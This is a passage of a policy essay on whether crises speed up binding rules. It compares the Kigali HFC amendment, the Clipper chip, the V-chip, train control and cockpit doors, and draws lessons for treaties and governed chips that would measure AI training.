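The theory has exceptions. A severe crisis can discredit the people in charge so badly that governments accept ideas without the usual years of revision. Some policy windows are predictable, and Cairney cites a study of Canada in which elections opened them most often. The theory is better at explaining past decisions than at forecasting new ones. It would be hard to refute, because researchers can blame almost any failure on a missing stream. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis acknowledge complaints that researchers have applied it loosely.

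### Seven years of talks and one long night

HFCs became common as replacements for the ozone-damaging gases that countries were phasing out under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. HFCs don't damage the ozone layer, but some warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2008, David Doniger of the American environmental group NRDC proposed moving HFCs from the UN climate talks to the Montreal Protocol. He recalls in NRDC's *The United States Finally Joins a Global Climate Treaty That Phases Down* that the climate talks had focused on carbon dioxide and given HFCs little attention.

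Micronesia and Mauritius made the first formal proposal for the amendment in 2009, and Morocco joined them, according to IGSD (2016), an environmental policy institute. IISD, which reports on environmental negotiations, records that governments considered the proposal that year at a meeting in Port Ghalib, Egypt. Canada, Mexico and the United States proposed their own version, which NRDC dates to 2009 and IGSD lists under 2010. Governments therefore had at least two proposals about six years before they adopted the Kigali Amendment.

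China and India at first wanted to keep HFCs in the climate talks, and they worried about the price of substitutes. In June 2013, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed to work together on a phase-down. India and the European Union submitted their own proposals in 2015, and that November all the parties agreed in Dubai to work toward an amendment the following year. After that, they argued mainly about dates and money. *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a draft review by the UN Environment Programme, describes how delegates in Kigali met through the night and reached agreement at 7:45 a.m. on October 15, 2016.

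Industry was partly ready to replace HFCs. According to UNEP, substitutes existed for many uses but not all, and some worked less well in very hot countries. European rules already required new car models to use gases with a much smaller effect on the climate, and chemical companies were selling one such gas. American makers of the new gases supported the amendment, which would increase their sales.

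Negotiators dealt with the missing technology by giving some countries more time. Most rich countries had to start cutting HFCs in 2019 and must reach an 85% cut by 2036. Most developing countries have until 2045 to reach an 80% cut, and ten hot countries, including India and Saudi Arabia, have until 2047 to reach 85%. An industry association's summary, *Kigali Amendment*, also lists a technology review every five years and a separate review that could give the hot countries two extra years before their first limit.

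The amendment took effect in January 2019, more than two years after its adoption. World production of HFCs peaked in 2023, 14 years after the first proposal, so the night of negotiations in Kigali was a very small part of the lead time.

### Whether there was a crisis

In 2016, HFC use was growing by 10% to 15% a year, doubling every five to seven years. The trend was serious, but the public did not learn of it suddenly. In DeLeo and colleagues' terms, HFCs were a problem revealed by indicators. The case fits Kingdon's theory, since proposals were waiting when the politics changed, but it cannot show what happens to an already drafted agreement after a disaster.

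The Kigali Amendment is some evidence against the view that binding agreements need a crisis. The closest thing to a crisis had come three decades earlier, when scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol two years later. At Kigali, negotiators could use the protocol's amendment procedure, its panel of technical experts and its fund for developing countries. The ozone crisis may thus have helped build an institution that later made agreement possible without a new crisis, but AI has no such institution.

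The case also doesn't show how much time the early drafts saved. The final amendment put countries into four groups with different terms, which was new to the protocol, and much of that compromise came from the bargaining. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a fully drafted text that was ready years before governments would accept it, and they call the amendment "off-the-shelf," which makes it sound quicker than it was. The drafts probably helped by giving the negotiators something specific to argue about.

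### What Chatham House would prepare

Wilkinson and colleagues think binding international rules for advanced AI are nearly impossible now because the United States and China are competing, international institutions are weak, and companies have far more money and expertise than their regulators. A crisis could briefly make inaction worse than cooperation.

They compare three past crises. The financial crisis of 2007–08 hit all the major economies at once, and governments responded with stricter rules for banks and a stronger international board to monitor risks. The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers within a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain reorganized its defenses, but little changed internationally because no institution had the authority to act. Covid-19 did far more damage than WannaCry but still produced little lasting cooperation. They attribute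 this to disputes over the virus's origin, distrust of experts and a weak World Health Organization.

They conclude from this that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules if its cause is clear, it harms all the major powers equally, and respected experts and institutions are already in place. Three cases chosen for their differences can suggest these conditions but hardly prove them. An AI crisis may also be unlikely to harm all the major powers equally. If an American company built a system that threatened China's security, the two governments would see the crisis differently.

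The table lists what Wilkinson and colleagues would prepare. Its last column adds a likely cause of delay after the crisis.

| Preparation | What would be ready | What could still cause delay |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaties in modules | Agreed scope, wording and duties | Ratification, and any equipment the duties require |
| Red lines | Unacceptable risks that trigger a set response | Proof that someone has crossed one |
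| Stronger AI safety institutes | Money and a formal role in crises | Access to secret projects |
| National emergency powers | Defined triggers, with limits set by courts | Lawsuits |
| Shutdown tools | Automatic blocks on dangerous outputs, and "kill switches" | Copies of models outside the developer's control |
| Response teams and outside monitoring | Experts from allied countries, watching for unusual AI behavior | Distrust between rivals |
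| Hotlines and information sharing | Contacts among governments and with companies | Military and commercial secrets |
| Joint investigations and exercises | Practice in finding and explaining a cause | Disputed evidence |
| Help for poorer countries | Trained staff and shared monitoring centers | Lack of money |
| Coordination among companies | Agreed roles in an emergency | Competition |
| Governance technology | Investment in tools such as chips that report their use | Design, manufacture and replacement of old chips |

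Most of this needs no new hardware. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that chips able to "call home" do not exist at scale. They suggest that governments encourage development through investment or purchases, but do not estimate how long development would take. They call their whole approach "second-best" because they would prefer governments to agree before a crisis.

### A treaty in months, chips in years

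The Chernobyl disaster, which Wilkinson and colleagues mention only briefly, is a better test of a prepared text than the Kigali Amendment. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted two conventions, one on warning other countries of nuclear accidents and one on helping them respond. Negotiators had guidelines to start from, because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published some on both subjects in the previous two years.

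Governments agreed on those conventions within months, but they only dealt with notifying other countries of accidents and sending help. A treaty on the safety of nuclear plants themselves did not follow until 1994, and the last reactor at Chernobyl kept running until 2000.

A treaty that relied on governed chips would have the same problem. In the illustrative schedule for a new chip, governments and engineers spend 18 months deciding what the chip must prove and agreeing on a standard. If a draft treaty settled both in a technical annex, the normal schedule would fall from 88–103 months to 70–85. The urgent schedule already develops the standard alongside the design, so it would save only the six months of specification and fall from 61–76 months to 55–70. A draft that called only for "verifiable limits" would save no time, because the chip's requirements would still be undecided.

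A draft agreement can also go out of date before it is used. A limit on training computation weakens as methods improve, whereas a kilogram of an HFC emitted ten years from now will warm the climate about as much as one emitted today. A draft for AI would therefore need either a way to update its numbers, as the MIRI draft has, or regular revision.

Old equipment also matters less for HFCs than for AI chips. The amendment limits the production and consumption of HFCs, but gas already in refrigerators can leak out for years. Each leak adds a little to global warming, so removing half the old refrigerators would prevent roughly half the harm. The harm from ungoverned chips does not fall in proportion to the number removed.

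Violations of a gas agreement are also easier to detect from a distance than a secret AI training run, which leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere. In 2018, scientists measuring the air noticed that emissions of a banned ozone-depleting gas had risen, and a year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China without having to enter a factory.

It would be risky for an AI agreement to copy the way the amendment sets limits for the ten hot countries. Those limits depend partly on the countries' HFC use from 2024 to 2026, years after the text was adopted, so a country could get a higher limit by using more in those years. Basing each country's AI quota on its future stock of chips would give every country a similar reason to buy more before the counting date.

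### When the easy measure is ready first

Another danger of preparing for a crisis is that policy windows favor whatever measures are ready, including poor ones. Kingdon built on an earlier theory that described organizations as full of "solutions looking for issues." If advocates hold proposals ready for any problem they can plausibly attach them to, the proposal that passes after a disaster may have little to do with it.

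Suppose investigators discover that a company has secretly trained a dangerous model. The appropriate response would be to require chips that measure training, but software that reports a chip's location is much closer to ready. Legislators might require the location software and consider the matter settled. Companies could then oppose a stronger rule by arguing that the government had already acted, and the chance to pass one might be gone before anyone had a way to measure training.

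A vague promise is even easier to adopt. Cairney cites the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, in which most countries agreed to the same measures but few had the conditions to carry them out. Nearly every government could likewise sign an AI treaty that doesn't give inspectors a method that works.

Wilkinson and colleagues accept part of this objection. They write that crises have often produced governance of some kind but have not reliably produced good governance, and that this is a reason to prepare better options. It is a good reason, but governments can still choose a worse option when a better one is available. Politicians facing an election may want results they can point to, and may prefer an export rule that takes effect in four days to a chip requirement that takes six years.

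A single agreement could require inspections immediately and governed chips by a fixed date. The Kigali Amendment offers some encouragement, since UNEP reports that all but one of the rich countries met their first two targets, for 2019 and 2024. But chemical companies could profit from selling the substitutes, whereas buyers gain little from a chip that restricts how they can use it. Supporters of the chip deadline would probably have to defend it for years after the crisis was no longer in the news.

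## The Clipper chip and the V-chip: proposals made in calm periods

Buyers have rarely wanted a chip that serves the government more than it serves them. In the 1990s, the US government tried to put functions it chose into two consumer products, although no disaster had created demand for them. The Clipper chip would have encrypted telephone calls while letting police with a court order decode them. The V-chip lets parents block television programs by rating. By 2000, the government had given up on Clipper, but it required a V-chip in every new television of ordinary size sold in the United States.

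### A telephone chip with spare keys

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. In the early 1990s it was becoming cheap enough for ordinary companies and individuals, and the FBI feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993), released on April 16, proposed a compromise in which Americans could have stronger encryption than most products then on sale offered, and the government would keep a way to decode it.

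Two telephones with Clipper devices would scramble each call with a temporary key. Each chip also had a permanent key, which it used to encrypt the temporary one. It sent the encrypted key and its own serial number along with the call. Police with a court order could record all this, read the serial number and take it to two federal agencies, each of which held one of the two numbers needed to work out that chip's permanent key. With the permanent key, the police could recover the temporary key and then the conversation. Leaving keys with a third party is called key escrow. A corrupt employee at one agency could not listen in, because one number alone was useless.

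The Clipper hardware was ready before the public argument began. In July 1993, John Podesta, an aide to President Clinton, explained that the government had awarded the design contract in late 1991 and that the encryption method drew on more than ten years of work by government cryptographers. But Clipper never met Cairney's other condition for a ready proposal, which is that enough people accept it.

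The government did not require anyone to use the chip. Podesta pointed out that private citizens had often bought secure products first developed for the government. So officials hoped that federal standards and purchases would spread this one too. The Attorney General was to buy several thousand devices with money from seized assets, according to the White House's *Presidential Decision Directives* (1993). In February 1994, the government adopted the technology as a federal standard.

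A voluntary program needed no vote in Congress and was hard to challenge in court. In *The Metaphor Is the Key*, the law professor Michael Froomkin (1995) concluded that the program broke no law, although he considered it an abuse of the process for setting technical standards. He thought the courts could rule either way on compulsory escrow. But a voluntary program gave the government little influence over the market. The Register puts the price of a programmed chip at about $30, so even an order for 9,000 would have been worth less than $300,000, which gave a company that sold millions of telephones little reason to redesign them.

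Voluntary use also left out the people the police most wanted to hear. Podesta conceded that anyone intent on avoiding wiretaps could buy other encryption, or use it on top of Clipper. Critics suspected that this would eventually lead the government to ban the alternatives. Podesta said the government would not propose such a law, but the privacy group EPIC later obtained FBI documents that, according to its *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s*, show the bureau believed encryption of this type had to be mandatory.

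### Four years of retreat

Opposition formed within weeks. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes an alliance of privacy groups, cryptographers and computer companies, including Apple, IBM and Microsoft. Its members didn't want the government to hold the keys, and companies disliked an expensive chip from a single supplier. When the government asked for public comments, only two of the 320 it received were positive. A CNN/Time poll found that 80% of Americans opposed the chip by March 1994.

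That year the computer scientist Matt Blaze also published a flaw in the chip's design, which Kehl and colleagues regard as the final blow. But for another three years the government kept trying to save key escrow. In a letter of July 20, Vice President Al Gore (1994) promised to work with industry on a cheaper system that companies could build into software and sell abroad. Senator Leahy (1994) replied the next day, in *Statement of Patrick Leahy on Vice President Gore's Clipper Chip Letter*, that this was no change in policy, since Clipper was still the standard for telephones.

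In October 1996, the government offered to let companies export stronger encryption for two years if they promised to develop products with recoverable keys. It would review their progress every six months. More than 50 companies eventually joined an alliance to work on such products, though it is unclear how many intended to build them. Jim Bidzos, who ran one of the alliance's founding companies, attacked the government's plan in the *New York Times* in September 1997.

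Foreign governments did not support key escrow either. In 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, declined to endorse it, and that October the European Commission rejected it. The US government dropped the policy around that time, and in 1999 it removed almost all restrictions on exporting retail encryption products.

To find out why, Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, interviewed 11 participants in the debate. Most gave great weight to the industry's warning that foreigners would not buy products the US government could decode. Bruce McConnell, who had co-chaired the government's committee on encryption, called industry "the biggest factor." A former technical director at the National Security Agency (NSA) disagreed and gave more credit to court rulings and protests over privacy.

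The recollections of eleven people more than 20 years later are not strong evidence, especially since several had campaigned against the policy. But the timing supports their account, because the government gave up soon after its allies refused to join and three years after Blaze published the flaw. An industry study in 1993 had counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones, so customers abroad had many alternatives. The White House (1994) had made it easier to export Clipper products to most countries, but that did not make foreign customers want them.

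The warning may have been exaggerated. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer when the government announced Clipper, told Jarvis and Martin that "nobody looked too closely" at it. He suggested that the government could have let Turkey, for example, hold the keys to products sold there. Even so, officials had no good answer to the warning.

### A television chip for parents

The V-chip lets parents decide which television programs to block. Broadcasters send each program's rating as a code in a part of the signal that viewers don't see. A parent enters a password and chooses which ratings to block, by age or by content such as violence. When a blocked program comes on, the screen goes black and the sound stops. If parents never set up the V-chip, the television works normally.

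Congress required the V-chip in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, a very large law mostly about competition among telephone, cable and broadcasting companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The V-Chip and TV Ratings* (2011), many in the television industry feared they would lose viewers and advertising because of the chip, and questioned whether the requirement violated free speech. But the same law let companies own more stations, which gave broadcasters a reason not to fight the whole bill. Three weeks after the law took effect, industry executives met Clinton and agreed under political pressure to create the ratings.

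Their first system, proposed in December 1996, gave only the age group a program was suitable for. Parents' groups and members of Congress complained that it did not give the reasons for a rating. In July 1997, most of the industry agreed to add letters for sex, violence, language and suggestive dialogue. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved the ratings and the technical rules on March 12, 1998, 25 months after the law took effect.

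The FCC had proposed requiring the V-chip in half of all new models by July 1998 and in the rest a year later. Manufacturers replied that they needed 18 to 24 months to design a new television and could not start until the rules were final. The FCC's *Technical Requirements to Enable Blocking of Video Programming based on Program Ratings* (1998) accepted most of this argument and postponed the deadlines to July 1, 1999, for half of new models with screens of 13 inches or more, and January 1, 2000, for the rest.

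Full compliance came almost 47 months after the law, and agreeing on the ratings and rules took more than half of that time. The V-chip was also an easy case, because it used the same part of the signal as captions for deaf viewers, which televisions of that size already had to display. The illustrative schedule for a governed AI chip allows 18 months for specification and standards, seven fewer than the V-chip needed, even though no rival government had a say in the television ratings.

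The deadlines applied only to new sets. Next TV's *FCC Approves V-Chip, TV Ratings* reported that owners of older sets would be able to buy a separate V-chip for about $50, but they didn't have to.

Few people used the V-chip. In surveys by the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health research group, 7% of parents said in 2001 that they had used it, and 15% in 2007. Only about a third of American households had children, so perhaps one household in 20 was using the chip by 2007. Among parents who knew they had a V-chip, 42% had used it, which implies that only about 36% of all parents knew they had one. Most of those who had used it found it very useful, but the FCC concluded in 2007 that the chip did little to protect children from violent programs. The mandate succeeded in getting manufacturers to install the chip, but the chip changed little in most homes.

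### Whether these were calm periods

The V-chip did not follow a particular disaster. Congress's reasons for the requirement, reprinted in the FCC's *Excerpts from V-Chip Legislation*, begin with television's general influence on children. But the public was worried. The encyclopedia article *V-Chip* describes growing criticism of television at the time and several well-publicized cases of youth violence that people blamed on it.

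Clipper's timing was not completely calm either. Terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center seven weeks before the announcement, killing six people. Jarvis and Martin think fear of terrorists using encryption was a main reason Clinton kept the existing controls. However, few Americans had seen encryption protect a criminal, while parents could see violent television any evening. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who had publicly defended Clipper, later said the FBI was not having much trouble with encryption in those years.

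The V-chip is therefore good evidence that a mandate can pass without a disaster, but only weak evidence that it can pass when nobody is worried. Lasting worry may even help hardware mandates more than a sudden shock, because engineers and regulators need years of political support. When two students killed 13 people at Columbine High School in April 1999, the V-chip rules had been final for 13 months and the first deadline was ten weeks away. The chip would probably not have prevented the shooting, but the timing shows that a requirement passed before a shock can be almost in force when the shock comes.

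Public concern about AI in 2026 looks more like the earlier worry about television than like true calm. But the V-chip addressed a specific worry in a way parents could immediately understand, and worries about AI are too varied for one chip to address.

### Why one chip passed and the other failed

The table compares the two chips with an AI chip that a government requires for checking limits on training.

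| | Clipper | V-chip | Governed AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Buyers, and exporters that lose sales | Television makers and buyers; broadcasters risk losing advertising | Chipmakers and data centers |
| Who gains | Police and intelligence agencies; buyers get encryption they could find elsewhere | Parents | Governments and the public |
| Who controls it | Federal agencies | The television's owner | One or more governments |
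| Foreign sales | Customers abroad distrust it | Little effect | At risk if one government has sole control |
| Route | Federal standard and purchases | Part of a large telecommunications law | Undecided, perhaps part of a defense bill |

The first two chips differ in every row, so we can't tell from them which difference mattered most. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which Congress passed in 1994, helps answer that. It required telephone companies to make sure police could still carry out court-ordered wiretaps as networks became digital. The law offered telephone customers nothing, it was not part of a larger bill, and no disaster had prompted it.

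So a requirement that serves the state can pass in a calm period. This one preserved a power that the police already had. It applied to networks inside the United States, so it did not threaten exports as Clipper did, and Congress authorized $500 million to help companies pay for the changes. Whether a requirement passes may depend more on who pays for it and how it affects foreign sales than on whether the buyer benefits.

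But the law passed only after a compromise that, according to Kehl and colleagues, did not require telephone companies to decode calls that customers had encrypted themselves. It therefore left out the problem that Clipper was supposed to solve. Supporters of governed chips could face a similar compromise if Congress offered to require chips to report their location but not to measure training.

### Chips that serve the state

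The V-chip was easy to accept mainly because owners could ignore it. In 2007, 85% of parents did not use it, and this harmed nobody outside their homes. Supporters of governed chips cannot offer data centers the same choice, because a chip's record of training would be almost worthless if those with something to hide could turn it off.

Nvidia draws a similar line between features owners control and features they don't. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* supports optional software tools but opposes built-in controls that could disable a chip remotely, and uses Clipper as its main historical warning. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) notes that China had already accused the company of hiding backdoors in its H20 chips, which Nvidia denies. Foreign customers can therefore distrust American chips even when no law requires built-in controls.

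The comparison with Clipper is a fair warning about trust, but it fits some mechanisms better than others. Clipper used a secret method to let one government listen to private conversations, whereas a governed chip could have a public design and reveal only how much computation a training run used. A chip that a government can switch off is closer to what Nvidia fears, because a mistake or a stolen key could stop a customer's work.

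Lost foreign sales may also be a weaker objection now than in the 1990s. Customers who disliked Clipper could choose from more than 100 foreign products, but very few suppliers make the best AI chips. The US government already keeps Nvidia's most advanced chips out of China, so Nvidia would lose few sales there under a new requirement. Customers in Europe, the Middle East and Southeast Asia are a bigger concern, and China would gladly offer them an alternative as its own chips improve.

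One response would be a version of Baker's idea about Turkey, in which the buyer's own government could be one of those that must sign each new rule for a flexHEG. Clipper divided its keys between two agencies of the same government, which did not reassure foreigners. But sharing control with the buyer's government needs an agreement among governments, and Clipper's supporters could not get one even from America's allies.

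Manufacturers could also combine the control with something customers want, such as protection against the theft of their models. Clipper offered a similar bargain, strong encryption in return for escrow, and failed partly because customers could get encryption without the escrow. An AI company would likewise prefer a chip that guards its models and reports nothing. The bargain would work only if no major supplier sold the protection separately, which would probably require a law.

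A government might also reward manufacturers by approving exports of governed chips more quickly than exports of ordinary ones. The 1996 offer to encryption companies suggests that many companies can sign up for such a reward without building much of the equipment. Giving the reward only after inspectors had tested finished chips would be safer, but manufacturers would then have to pay for development with no guarantee of a return.

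On the model of the wiretap law, the duty could fall on data centers as well as on chipmakers. A few companies own most of the large American sites, and a rule for those sites need not apply to chips sold abroad. If the government paid for the equipment, owners would have less reason to resist. This could work for domestic limits on AI, but it would not solve the problem of trust between rivals.

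Even with all these changes, a mandate for governed chips would be harder to pass than the V-chip mandate, because companies would lose money or secrecy for a benefit that goes mostly to other people. A strong enough sense of danger could outweigh those losses. Supporters of automatic train controls and stronger cockpit doors got their mandates only after people had died.

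## Train control and cockpit doors: devices required after disasters

On September 12, 2008, a commuter train ran past a red signal in Chatsworth, a neighborhood of Los Angeles, and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. Thirty-four days later, a new law required railroads to install equipment that could have stopped the train, but they took more than 12 years to get it working.

A law requiring stronger cockpit doors passed 69 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Airlines finished installing the doors less than 17 months later. Both laws passed within weeks of a disaster, but the train equipment took almost nine times as long to install as the doors.

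### How train control stops a train

Positive train control connects computers on locomotives with trackside equipment and dispatchers' offices, mostly by radio. The office sends each train its speed limits and the stretch of track it may use. The trackside equipment reports signal colors and switch positions. The locomotive's computer finds the train's location, usually by satellite, and calculates its stopping distance, which can be several miles for a large freight train.

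Suppose a train needs one mile to stop, and a signal three miles ahead is red. As the train nears the last point where it could brake in time, its computer warns the driver, then applies the brakes if the driver does nothing. GAO's audit *Positive Train Control* (2015) explains that such a system could have prevented the Chatsworth collision. Investigators believe the driver there missed a signal because he was texting.

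Positive train control can do little to prevent most railroad deaths. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018) counts 7,695 deaths in the ten years to February 2016. About 95% of the victims were trespassers or people hit at road crossings, and only 75 were passengers.

### Decades of advice before the law

In August 1969, two commuter trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, first recommended automatic train control in 1970. The NTSB (2021) counted 154 accidents it had investigated between 1969 and 2019 that train control could have prevented.

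The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which makes the rules, thought the system cost too much. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Railroad Safety Programs* describes an estimate by the FRA's advisory committee that the system would cost the largest railroads between $1.2 billion and $7.8 billion over 20 years. Preventing accidents would save them at most about $850 million. In 2005, the FRA still concluded that it could not justify a mandate on cost-benefit grounds.

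In 2005, a train in Graniteville, South Carolina, went through a switch left in the wrong position and hit a parked train, releasing chlorine gas and killing nine people. The accident helped persuade members of Congress to propose requiring train control. The House passed a bill in October 2007, and the Senate passed its own version on August 1, 2008, six weeks before the Chatsworth collision. *House Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 2095* (2008), a summary for senators, shows that the House wanted train control by the end of 2014 and the Senate by the end of 2018. Twelve days after the collision, the House approved a compromise with a deadline of December 31, 2015. President Bush signed it on October 16.

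Congress had therefore done most of its work on the bill before the crisis, as Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict. The Chatsworth collision may have brought the law forward by only a few months, or by a year or two if the bill would otherwise have died when that Congress ended.

After the collision, the system still failed a cost-benefit test. In 2009, the FRA estimated that it would cost $850 million a year to maintain and bring $90 million a year in safety benefits. Governed AI chips would probably fail the same test, since measuring training runs would have prevented few past accidents, if any. Such a test is a poor guide if the main danger is a catastrophe that has never happened. But legislators can also overpay to prevent a repeat of the last disaster. The Congressional Research Service suggests that sensors at road crossings might have done more for safety than preventing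 train collisions alone.

### Why installation took 12 years

The law gave railroads a little over seven years to design, make and install more than 20 major components. Some existed in some form, but nobody had designed them to work with so many others. The FRA put the total cost at about $14 billion. According to GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2013), most railroads were by then reporting that they would miss the deadline.

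GAO interviewed 29 railroads for its 2015 audit. Twenty expected to finish one to five years late, and three could not give a date. The table lists problems that the railroads said were delaying their work or might delay it.

| Problem | Railroads that named it, out of 29 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Combining and testing components | 22 | A small railroad found thousands of defects |
| Developing components | 21 | The central servers for the most common system were still in final testing |
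| Too few staff at the FRA | 21 | The FRA had 13 technical staff, and a safety plan could exceed 5,000 pages |
| Making different railroads' systems work together | 19 | Some railroads shared track with companies that used a different system |
| Waiting for a larger railroad | 16 | Caltrain, near San Francisco, also used track that other companies had not equipped |
| Approval of radio poles | 8 | Railroads lost at least a year |
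| Radio spectrum | 7 | More than half of commuter railroads lacked the frequencies they needed |

Suppliers were scarce too. Only two companies made the central servers, and only two made the locomotive computers. One small railroad had trouble getting suppliers to return its calls until a large railroad intervened. The largest freight railroads did not report trouble paying, but one small railroad expected to spend $32 million, what it would normally spend on capital projects in ten years.

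The delay over radio poles surprised even the FRA. Railroads had put up about 10,000 poles without the required reviews of their effects on the environment and historic sites, including those of Native American tribes. In 2013, the Federal Communications Commission asked them to stop until it had worked out how to review the poles. Getting spectrum was also slow. Next TV's *FCC* reported that an Amtrak executive told senators the company had struggled to buy frequencies on the open market and that the commission had not accepted its requests for some. A permit that nobody had planned for could also delay a mandate for governed chips.

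Getting the railroads' systems to work together took longest. Trains often run on other companies' tracks, so a locomotive from one railroad has to be able to receive signals from another. By mid-2018, 93% of freight locomotives had working equipment, but the system was operating on only 66% of the freight routes that needed it. Among passenger railroads, 73% of locomotives had working equipment, and the system was operating on 2% of the routes that needed it. In March 2019, only 38 of the 227 pairs of railroads that needed compatible systems had them, according to Progressive Railroading's *GAO* (2019).

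Chips that measure training could have a similar problem. If a training run used chips from two manufacturers, each manufacturer's guarantee processors would have to read and trust the other's list of completed operations. Otherwise, a government could have the device in 90% of its chips and still be unable to measure its largest training runs.

As the 2015 deadline approached, railroads threatened to stop running trains unless they got more time, which Planetizen compared to blackmail. On October 29, 2015, Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018. Railroads that had installed all the hardware and obtained their spectrum by then could get up to two more years. The FRA could have fined one or two late railroads, but nearly all of them were late, so enforcing the deadline could have shut down much of the network. Because so few manufacturers make AI chips, a government could face the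 same choice between letting them keep selling ordinary chips and stopping most sales.

The mandate also became narrower. It covered freight lines that carried certain poisonous chemicals, so railroads could avoid it by sending those chemicals another way. The FRA changed its rule to allow for this, and the change was expected to remove about 10,000 of the original 70,000 miles of track from the mandate.

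On December 29, 2020, two days before the final deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that train control was operating on all 57,536 route miles where it was required.

### A door that technicians could fit overnight

Before September 2001, cockpit doors mainly gave pilots privacy. Many were designed to swing open or let air through if the plane suddenly lost pressure, and flight attendants often carried keys. The law of November 19, 2001, required the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to mandate stronger doors without first asking for public comments. The FAA published the rule on January 15, 2002, and gave airlines until April 9, 2003, to comply.

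The rule, the FAA's *Security Considerations in the Design of the Flightdeck on Transport Category Airplanes* (2002), requires a door to withstand impacts of 300 joules at its weakest points, such as the latch and hinges. That is roughly the energy of a 175-pound man running into it at six miles an hour. The handle must withstand a pull of 250 pounds, and the door must stop handgun bullets and grenade fragments. The door had to delay an attacker until others could act, but the FAA did not expect it to keep out someone with plenty of time or special tools.

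The FAA could write the rule quickly because a group of government and industry specialists had been working on such a standard since 1999. Installation was simple. Each door worked by itself, so one airline did not have to wait for another. Manufacturers said technicians could fit a door overnight, and airlines had already replaced doors on 340 planes in less than two months. The FAA expected another 6,631 planes to need new doors.

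Designing the doors was harder, because a door that kept out an attacker still had to protect the plane in a sudden loss of pressure. Walker reported in 2002 that much of the certification was still unfinished and that some people considered the deadline unrealistic.

On October 9, 2001, four weeks after the attacks and before the final door design was ready, the FAA let airlines add bars and bolts without the usual approvals. Most did so quickly, and in January the FAA required the rest to follow. Its permission for these makeshift locks was due to expire on the deadline for the new doors, so airlines could not keep them instead. A few airlines had installed strong doors that still lacked final certification by then, and the FAA's *Flightcrew Compartment Access and Door Designs* (2003) gave them until July 31 to get it.

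A government could do the same with chips. It could accept location software or a simple retrofit immediately, but only until a deadline for installing a stronger mechanism. Companies could then put off the stronger mechanism only by persuading the government to extend the deadline.

On the day of the deadline, the FAA said airlines had met it. Flight International reported that 10,000 planes worldwide had the new doors, including 5,800 in the United States. The FAA had estimated the cost at $12,000 to $17,000 per plane, but Breaking Travel News' *Airlines Meet FAA`s Door Deadline* gives a typical price of $30,000 to $50,000 for the door alone. At that price, 5,800 doors would cost $174 million to $290 million, or about 1% to 2% of the cost of train control.

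The door rule also gained an exception for cargo planes. By early 2003, Congress had limited the FAA's power to enforce the rule on them, and that July the FAA's *Flightdeck Security on Large Cargo Airplanes* (2003) let cargo operators use approved security procedures instead. Yet the FAA had warned in 2002 that existing rules could not ensure that attackers would be kept off cargo planes.

### What the crises shortened

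The table separates the time needed to pass each law from the time needed to install the device.

| | Train control | Cockpit doors |
|---|---|---|
| Early work | First NTSB recommendation in 1970 | Specialists begin work on a standard in 1999 |
| Disaster | September 12, 2008 | September 11, 2001 |
| Law | October 16, 2008 | November 19, 2001 |
| Full use | December 29, 2020 | April 9, 2003 |
| Disaster to law | 34 days | 69 days |
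| Law to full use | 4,457 days | 506 days |
| Share of total time spent passing the law | Less than 1% | 12% |

The crisis seems to have barely sped up the installation of train control. Railroads finished two years after the deadline in the Senate's bill, which had passed before the collision. Several told GAO that their schedules would stay the same whether or not Congress extended the deadline. The law did start the work on most lines, and many railroads might never have installed the system without it. After that, a stricter deadline could not resolve technical problems such as an unfinished server.

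The 2001 attacks sped up the installation of cockpit doors because the FAA let airlines start before designs had their usual approvals. The attacks probably sped up the legal requirement much more. Specialists had spent two years on a standard, but within ten weeks of the attacks Congress had ordered airlines to strengthen doors on planes already in service.

Two mandates are too few to predict from how long one for AI chips would take, especially since the two devices were so different. A tool that checks the location of one chip at a time is more like a cockpit door, while a system that measures AI training across thousands of chips is more like train control. That system's enclosures would also have to resist attack for years, whereas a cockpit door only has to hold for minutes.

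If a mandate for such a system missed its deadline by as much as the train control mandate did, a seven-year plan would take almost 12 years. A crisis might get the mandate through Congress in a month, but that would save little of that time.

### Deaths during the delay, and a locked door

Fatal crashes continued while railroads installed train control. In December 2013, a commuter train in the Bronx entered a curve with a 30-mph limit at 82 mph and derailed, killing four people. In May 2015, an Amtrak train in Philadelphia took a 50-mph curve at 106 mph, and eight people died. Two more crashes, in Washington State in December 2017 and South Carolina in February 2018, killed five people where railroads were still installing the system after the original deadline had passed.

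Older equipment could have prevented some of these deaths. Several railroads already had signals that would have slowed the train in the Bronx, and after the crash the FRA ordered the railroad there to add speed controls. Until it did, a second crew member had to help control trains at certain places. In 2014 the FRA also asked Congress for the power to require other safety technology on particular lines until train control was ready. Governments could likewise use inspections and cameras while they waited for governed chips.

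The stronger doors created a new danger. On March 24, 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit, and the co-pilot locked him out. The door had an emergency keypad in case the pilots were unconscious, but someone inside could block it. The captain tried and failed to break the door down. The co-pilot flew the plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

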